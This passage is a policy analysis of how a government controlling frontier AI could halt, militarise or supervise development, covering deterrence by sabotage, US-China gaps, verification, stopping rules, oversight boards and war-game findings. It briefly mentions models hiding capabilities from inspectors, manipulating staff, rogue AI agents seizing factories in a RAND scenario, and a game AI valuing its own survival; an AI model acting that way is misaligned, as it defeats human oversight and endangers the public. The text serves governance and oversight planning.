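If all four are true, any government that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect sabotage, so none will try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of attacks that starts with spying, then moves to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, and open cyberattacks on power and cooling. Missile strikes on data centres are near the top, just below wider war. Burying the data centres would not help much, because building them underground would take three to five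 times as long and saboteurs could strike in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that a rival state could sabotage a superintelligence project. Harris and Harris were told that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, and that an attacker could disable a $2 billion data centre with cheap equipment. Training runs also fail without sabotage, so a victim might not realise that anyone had interfered.

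The third premise is the weakest. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They allow that this might change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But by then the attacker might have only weeks to act, and copies of the weights could survive the destruction of any one building.

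The second premise has a related difficulty. Nobody agrees on when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable. A government might strike too late, or strike an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce in advance what they would attack and why, and to let each other inspect data centres. These precautions are sensible, but states that trusted each other enough to take them would already have much of the trust needed for a treaty, which this theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

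A halt would leave rival states little to sabotage. A secret military site would be the obvious target, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American Manhattan Project. Supervised companies would probably keep training models and serving customers such as hospitals and banks from some of the same buildings, so an attack would disrupt those services too. That might deter an attacker or make the resulting crisis worse.

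### What a halt would cost

How much the United States would lose by halting alone depends on how far ahead it is. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A late November 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could reach nine months. By then, the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had made it harder to train other models on their models' answers.

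Other measurements give different results. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and the best American model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That gap of only 3 percent was down from 15 percent earlier in the year. On another index, Tom's Hardware reported 47 points for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one. A gap in points depends heavily on how hard the test is, so a gap in months is a better guide to what the United States would lose by halting.

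Government testers also disagree. In May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was growing, though an independent index cited in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* showed the gap holding steady. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, only four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A gap of six to nine months seems a fair estimate for late 2026.

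The American lead in compute would last longer. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). These figures compare companies, not countries, but they suggest that American developers could restart quickly after a halt if they kept their chips.

A halt also gives up more progress per month than it would have a year earlier. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reported. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

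Suppose the United States leads China by seven months of progress, measured at the old pace. Each month, American developers now make two months of progress by that measure, and Chinese developers still make one. Without a halt, the American lead would grow to 19 months after a year (7 + 24 − 12). If the United States stopped for the first six months, its lead would be back to seven months at the end of the year. If it stopped for the whole year, it would end five months behind.

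Each of those assumptions could be wrong. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the speed-up, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Chinese developers say that AI is speeding up their research too, which would let them gain more ground during a halt. But they have reportedly learned a lot from American models, and a halt would leave them no new ones to learn from. The true lead may also be larger than it looks, because the comparisons use released models. Zvi points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

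A halt of a few months therefore seems unlikely to lose the United States its lead, but a one-sided halt of a year or more probably would. Transferring development to the military could also shrink the lead if many researchers left. NDTV reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has used China's progress to argue against heavy regulation. That argument is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker if China stops too.

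### What an agreement would change

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*, would have the United States and China slow down together. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5 percent of AI chips and keep them at audited sites. Building the technology to check this would take one or two years, and the plan assumes nobody could develop dangerous AI on untraceable chips for about ten years. AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s. Both countries would then pause development when AI reached roughly the level of a human genius, to work out how to align more capable systems.

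Even if 98.5 percent of the world's chips were accounted for, 150,000 of every ten million could be missing. That is more than the secret project of 100,000 chips that worried the AI Futures Project. The missing chips would matter much more if one government had them than if they were spread among many small owners.

The critics mostly object to the politics. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. This is a serious problem, but it shrinks as the American lead does, because a country that expects to lose its advantage within a year has less to give up.

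Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the plan's openness about how developers train their models but objects that it has no procedures for making decisions. The plan explains how each side would see the other's chips, but gives much less detail on who would decide, for instance, that a model was safe enough for the pause to end. Two governments could agree on every inspection and still have a dispute over that decision.

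Actual diplomacy is far less advanced than Plan A. The US and Chinese governments launched a dialogue on AI risks after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping it a modest exchange of technical advice, without arms-control negotiations. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two sides to use it to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. The two aims are compatible for now, since engineers could test inspection methods before politicians agree on what to inspect.

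William MacAskill's international project would also change the ranking. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies, which would reassure American allies more than China. The satellite organisation Intelsat, which they have suggested as a model, shows how a rival might respond. The United States held 61 percent of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but China joined Intelsat in 1977. A rival may join a project led by another state if membership is useful and the leader's share of power falls over time. But a rival would be much harder to persuade if the project might soon be able to disarm it.

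Without an agreement, supervising the companies would probably provoke rivals less than a military transfer and give up less of the lead than a long halt. A halt becomes much more attractive if there is an agreement and China keeps it, because neither side falls behind. Supervision would still suit a deal like Plan A, under which development continues within limits. A military transfer benefits least from an agreement, because one of its main purposes is secrecy.

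### What inspectors would have to check

| Option | What a rival would need to check | What would be hardest to check |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | That large data centres are not training new models, and that the armed forces have stopped too | Small hidden clusters and research into better methods |
| Military transfer | What the models can do, and whether anyone is preparing them for an attack | Almost everything, because the sites and the work are secret |
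| Supervised company operation | That training stays within agreed limits, including for models the companies use only internally | Whether officials have secretly allowed an exception |

Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own country in a war. Katzke and Futerman cite research attributing the rarity of arms-control treaties to this problem. It is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and when the technology is used throughout the economy. They expect a superintelligence project to avoid both difficulties, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to superintelligence also serve ordinary customers and the Pentagon, often with closely related models.

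Governments could make inspection easier by keeping the chips that train new models away from the ones that run military systems, as Katzke and Futerman suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems inspect the code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, so that no foreign official sees the code. But both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

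During Gorbachev's first nuclear testing halt, American scientists set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site. The instruments could detect an explosion while revealing few other secrets. Electricity meters might similarly help verify a complete shutdown of AI development, because an idle data centre uses far less power. They would be much less useful if the data centre kept serving customers, since a meter can't show whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one.

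## Stopping rules, order of steps and reversibility

A government that has taken over frontier AI can combine halting the work, giving it to the military and supervising the companies, so it has to decide which comes first. It could stop training for six weeks while inspectors examine the project, then choose the next step when they report. Or it could let development continue but give particular people the power to stop it.

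*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders. This advice suggests starting with steps officials can undo. But each change of plan unsettles the staff, and a government that announces an inspection before securing the model weights gives people time to hide a copy. Guards and access controls should therefore probably come first, since officials can easily remove them later.

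### Seven safety features

The paper by Hastings-Woodhouse on a centralized government project has detailed proposals for building stopping power into a project that is already running. It draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether such a project should exist. It doesn't say how many experts took part or how far they agreed, so its seven features are informed suggestions that nobody has yet tried on a project of this kind:

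- duties to report dangerous capabilities, with protected ways to raise an alarm or disagree;
- rules for pausing, both in an emergency and at planned checkpoints;
- a board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project;
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe;
- a division that tracks rival states' progress and plans for crises;
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements;
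- a plan for AI systems that do AI research, with limits on their authority and on how far they may speed up the work.

The last of these includes a speed limit because, if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, and the project would not have those hours.

### When work would have to stop

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every few months, whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown by a set factor. That factor could follow the companies' own 2025 policies, which called for new tests at every doubling (OpenAI), fourfold increase (Anthropic) or sixfold increase (Google DeepMind). Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind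 twice.

The threshold for a pause would be higher than for a report, to give leaders some warning. For instance, a team might have to report a model that helped a trained biologist with one difficult step in making a weapon, and stop work on a model that could guide an amateur through the whole process. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that many existing tests measure much weaker abilities, and that good tests for the dangerous ones would be expensive. If researchers clearly could not develop reliable tests in time, that alone would be a reason to pause.

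The project would also stop at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training run, after it, before staff start using the model internally, and before the model gets wider access to systems, data or computing power. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. Nuclear regulators already require something similar. For example, the designers of an American reactor must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

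Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary. A government that applied these checkpoints strictly would in effect halt development until the science improved. Officials who wanted to keep going would be tempted to accept a weaker safety case. That temptation may be smaller in a national project, where one set of thresholds would apply to everybody, than in a competitive market. Anthropic's policy, for example, let the company lower its own safeguards if a less careful rival overtook it. But a national project would still face foreign competition, which officials could use to excuse almost any exception.

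### Who could stop it

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once by contacting a designated senior person, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this post, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team within an hour. The board and a senior government official would learn of any credible threat within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume the run.

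The president could also order a halt, but only through the same designated person, because the data centres would have no outside connection for switching them off remotely. One sick, frightened or disloyal person could therefore block both routes. Putting a second person on duty in another building would be a cheap improvement.

There are good precedents for letting junior staff stop work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to signal a fault and stop the line, and many construction firms let workers refuse a dangerous job. A saboteur, or an employee who opposes the whole project, might stop work repeatedly, but a brief stop is cheap. If a cluster cost $10 million a day to run, an hour's false alarm would waste about $420,000. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a milder rule, under which staff could only request a pause and auditors would review the request quickly. That would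 be enough if dangerous behaviour took days to develop, but not if it took minutes.

Many disagreements are less urgent, as when an engineer thinks a whole line of research is unsafe but cannot point to an emergency. For these, the project would have a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection, and the employee can appeal. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. The panel would have to settle the dispute, whereas some government dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear the complaint.

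The law gives dissenters uncertain protection. Federal contractors can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer would struggle to prove that an AI system nobody fully understands poses one. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

### The board

Civilians would lead the board, and Congress would give it power to forbid training above a new compute threshold or using a model for particular kinds of research. Two existing nuclear bodies are partial precedents. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five experts, no more than three from one party, but the Department of Energy can reject its advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, though the law doesn't require its members to have any particular expertise.

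The board would need a simple majority for decisions that the project could easily reverse, and a supermajority to resume training after a pause or deploy a new model. On a five-member board where four had to agree to resume, any two could keep the project paused. This seems right, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unsafe run. The board would have no say in how the government used its models against rivals. This limits the board's power, but it also means that officials could recklessly use a model the board had approved as technically safe.

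A president who could dismiss the two cautious members would get the run approved anyway. Trump's removal of a nuclear regulator in 2025 suggests that Congress would need to protect members with more than a fixed term. For example, it could require all training to stop while the board has too few members to vote.

### Soldiers and company staff

The same rule can work differently depending on who has to follow it. The table applies the seven features to soldiers under orders and to company staff under official supervision.

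| Feature | Soldiers under orders | Company staff under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Urgent reports already have fixed routes; fails if a commander screens bad news | Staff see problems first; fails if managers or lawyers screen reports |
| Pauses | A halt ordered from above takes effect fast; junior people may not dare to start one | Engineers often stop faulty runs; shares and deadlines discourage it |
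| Board | Fails if the president claims that military command overrides it | Resembles ordinary regulation; fails if members want jobs in the industry |
| Audit and risk team | Inspectors exist, but secrecy can keep them out | Auditors can compare companies, but depend on company data |
| Tracking rivals | Intelligence staff have the skills; may exaggerate a threat to justify speed | Companies lack the intelligence and have the same motive to exaggerate |
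| Verification project | Secrecy makes foreign partners hard to attract | Chipmakers have the skills but little reason to restrict their products |
| Limits on automated research | Soldiers would obey a limit but might not notice a breach | Staff would notice a breach but gain from speed |

The armed forces are better than companies at the steps that must happen quickly. In 1959 the US government set up the CRITIC system to send vital intelligence to the White House. In its first year, delivery times fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff still practise sending such messages in under ten minutes, and an AI project could hold similar drills.

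Subordinates would find it harder to halt work in the military than in a company, though not impossible. On an American military firing range, anyone who sees something unsafe can call a ceasefire. But a private who does so can usually point to a visible danger, such as a person standing in the wrong place. A junior officer who thought that a model was concealing its abilities would be asking a general to delay the schedule on a hunch. Soldiers may refuse unlawful orders, but an order to continue a risky training run would probably be lawful.

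Company staff can resign and talk to other employers, so they have less to fear from a superior. But they may have more money to lose, and a foreign engineer whose visa depends on the company also has a good deal to fear. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. That rule might let an engineer refuse to work on a dangerous model, but it wouldn't let the engineer stop everyone else from working on it.

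Audits could fail badly under military control. US law lets the defence secretary block an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, though the secretary must then notify Congress. A statute for a military AI project would need to remove that power over safety inquiries, and the armed forces would probably object.

### What a government cannot undo

A choice is reversible if the government can abandon it later and return to roughly where it started. That depends on how much of the old arrangement still exists, and four parts of it decay:

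- Staff disperse, taking their tacit knowledge with them.
- Secrets tend to stay secret. Officials can declassify a training method, but they rarely hurry, and meanwhile researchers who know it can't discuss it with colleagues outside.
- Laws expire. When the legal basis for an order lapses, the order may end before its purpose has been achieved.
- Nobody can reliably recall copied weights, whether a spy stole them or an official sent them to another agency.

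The table ranks the options by how easily a government could undo them, with 1 the easiest. The ranking is based on a halt of about six months.

| What decays | Halt | Military transfer | Supervised company operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Secrecy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Legal authority | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Copied weights | 1 | 2 | 3 |

How the options rank on keeping staff depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. Suppose that 5 percent of the remaining staff leave each month during a halt. After six months 74 percent would remain, slightly more than the 69 percent who stayed under supervision with strict security checks in the earlier example. After a year only 54 percent would remain, about the same as under the military transfer in that example. A halt longer than a year could be the hardest choice to reverse, unless the government paid people to stay.

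A halt creates few new secrets because most of the work has stopped. Supervisors would classify some findings, while a military project might classify nearly everything. A halt is also the easiest of the three to reverse legally, because companies can restart when the order lapses, but the law behind it could expire before inspectors had finished. If the law behind supervision lapsed, the companies would still have their models and staff. Ending a military project's legal authority would not bring back the researchers who had left or remove copies of the models from the military commands that had received them.

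This order does not hold for copied weights. During a halt, officials can store the weights securely offline. A military site might send copies to several commands, but those copies would remain under American law. Supervised companies serve customers from many data centres, which gives foreign spies more chances to steal the weights, and a later president could not recover a copy that China had stolen.

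These rankings suggest that a government should start with a short halt, move on to supervision, and transfer models to the military only if it finds a strong reason. The opposite order would be much harder. Civilians gradually lost custody of American nuclear weapons and never regained it, and an AI project would also have to rehire people who had left. But the rankings cover only what the government starts with. Both military transfer and supervision may produce a more dangerous model, which could lead to a permanent loss of control. During a long halt, the United States could lose its lead over China, which might be nearly as hard to reverse.

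### Is a short inspection worth it?

Suppose the government is considering halting the project for several weeks so that inspectors can examine it. Let p be the probability that the project is unsafe, s the probability that inspectors discover this in time if it is unsafe, L the loss from a disaster, and C the loss from halting. The halt is worthwhile when p × s × L is greater than C.

With p = 0.05, s = 0.4 and L = 100, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2, so the stop is worthwhile if it costs less than 2 percent of what the disaster would cost. For a $10 trillion disaster, that limit is $200 billion. Anthropic's reported computing commitments of $518 billion over ten years average about $4.3 billion a month. Leaving the computers of five companies with commitments of that size idle for two months would waste about $43 billion, and delayed products and lost ground to rivals would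 add to the cost.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Highest cost at which the stop pays |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| p falls to 0.01 | 0.4 |
| p rises to 0.10 | 4 |
| s falls to 0.1 | 0.5 |
| s rises to 0.8 | 4 |
| L falls to 50 | 1 |
| L rises to 1,000 | 20 |

Disagreements about AI are mostly about p and L, and a government can't settle them by decree. But it can raise s by hiring better inspectors and letting them examine the weights and training records and interview staff privately. Doubling s would increase the value of the stop as much as doubling the likelihood of the danger.

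The calculation also implies that inspection should continue only while another month would add more benefit than it costs. If a second month would raise s from 0.4 to 0.5, it would add 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 to the benefit. If each month costs 1, the first month is worth it and the second isn't.

Inspectors can also condemn a safe project. Let f be the chance that they do so when the project is safe, and F the harm from the further delay. The stop is then worthwhile when p × s × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × f × F. If f is 0.1 and F is 10, false alarms do an average harm of 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95, which lowers the highest acceptable C from 2 to 1.05. If f rises above about 0.21, the stop does more harm than good even if C is zero. False alarms matter this much because 95 in 100 projects are safe in this example, so inspectors have many more chances to raise one.

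The formula assumes that officials act on what inspectors find. If there were only an even chance of that, the benefit would fall by half. The formula also treats a missed danger as no worse than having no inspection, though a clean report might persuade people to drop other precautions. p and s may also be connected, because the most dangerous model could be the one best able to hide from inspectors. Estimates of s from tests on ordinary faulty models would then be too high. An inspection also covers only one version of a project. Developers may have a very different model a few months later, so the government would have to repeat the stop or keep inspectors there permanently.

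### What crisis games have found

Researchers have tried to learn how officials would behave by putting them in invented AI crises. In a tabletop exercise, players take roles such as president or company executive, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. The research organisation RAND runs a series of these exercises called "Day After AGI". Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios around October 2025, when the first results were published. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds.

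*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 50 people in four groups played the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The scenario began after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were taking over factories.

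The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They favoured a forceful response and preparations around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help with containment if it was a rogue AI. They couldn't do both, and at first they didn't know which was true. Every group wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could do it. They had no detailed list of what to switch off first, and the companies that ran the systems would have had to help. Some players wanted physical off switches in case the attacker had taken over the software. A government that expects to use a halt in an emergency would need to solve these problems beforehand.

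*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND scenario, which comes closer to a takeover. Six groups of players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach human-level AI within a year. An American company then announced that it had already succeeded and asked for government support. Players who worried most about China wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work. Those who worried most about the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures, which might include any stopping rules that slowed them down.

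*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a model that the government had funded. The players had no thresholds agreed in advance, so they spent time debating whether this was a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. A government supervising its own AI companies would be in much the same position.

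RAND's largest published exercise of this kind concerned biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their top priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which would help regardless of what the government did about AI.

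In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, players compete as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the game's three senior facilitators over 43 games. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Cooperation usually required a government to impose it, through a partnership or nationalization, and even then players often deceived each other. Stealing weights or research secrets was among the most common moves, which supports securing the weights first.

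The AI Futures Project runs exercises based on *AI 2027* and, according to SHRM, has led more than 200 people through them. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen people. Each half-hour round represented several months. Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler's roll produced an AI that would put its own survival before the good of humanity.

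A player in two later exercises reported that humanity won easily in the one where cautious and capable American leaders negotiated a long international pause. In the other, China's leaders were the cautious ones and the American players behaved as people expect them to. China had little to offer the Americans in return for stopping, and the AIs won easily. The pause exercise resembled Plan A, which assumes that the government follows the AI Futures Project's recommendations, as the group's Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare. The exercise therefore offers some evidence about what might happen after leaders choose to stop, but almost none about whether they would.

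Games like these can't show which option is safest. Facilitators decide what each move achieves, and players in RAND's games usually get worse news in the second turn. The players are volunteers with an interest in AI, and they face no real consequences if they choose badly. The samples are also so small that agreement between groups could be chance. Even if groups of this kind chose a particular response only 47 percent of the time, four groups would all choose it about once in twenty tries. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the games are more useful for preparing. For example, a player who asks for a list of data centres to shut down and learns that none exists has found a real gap.
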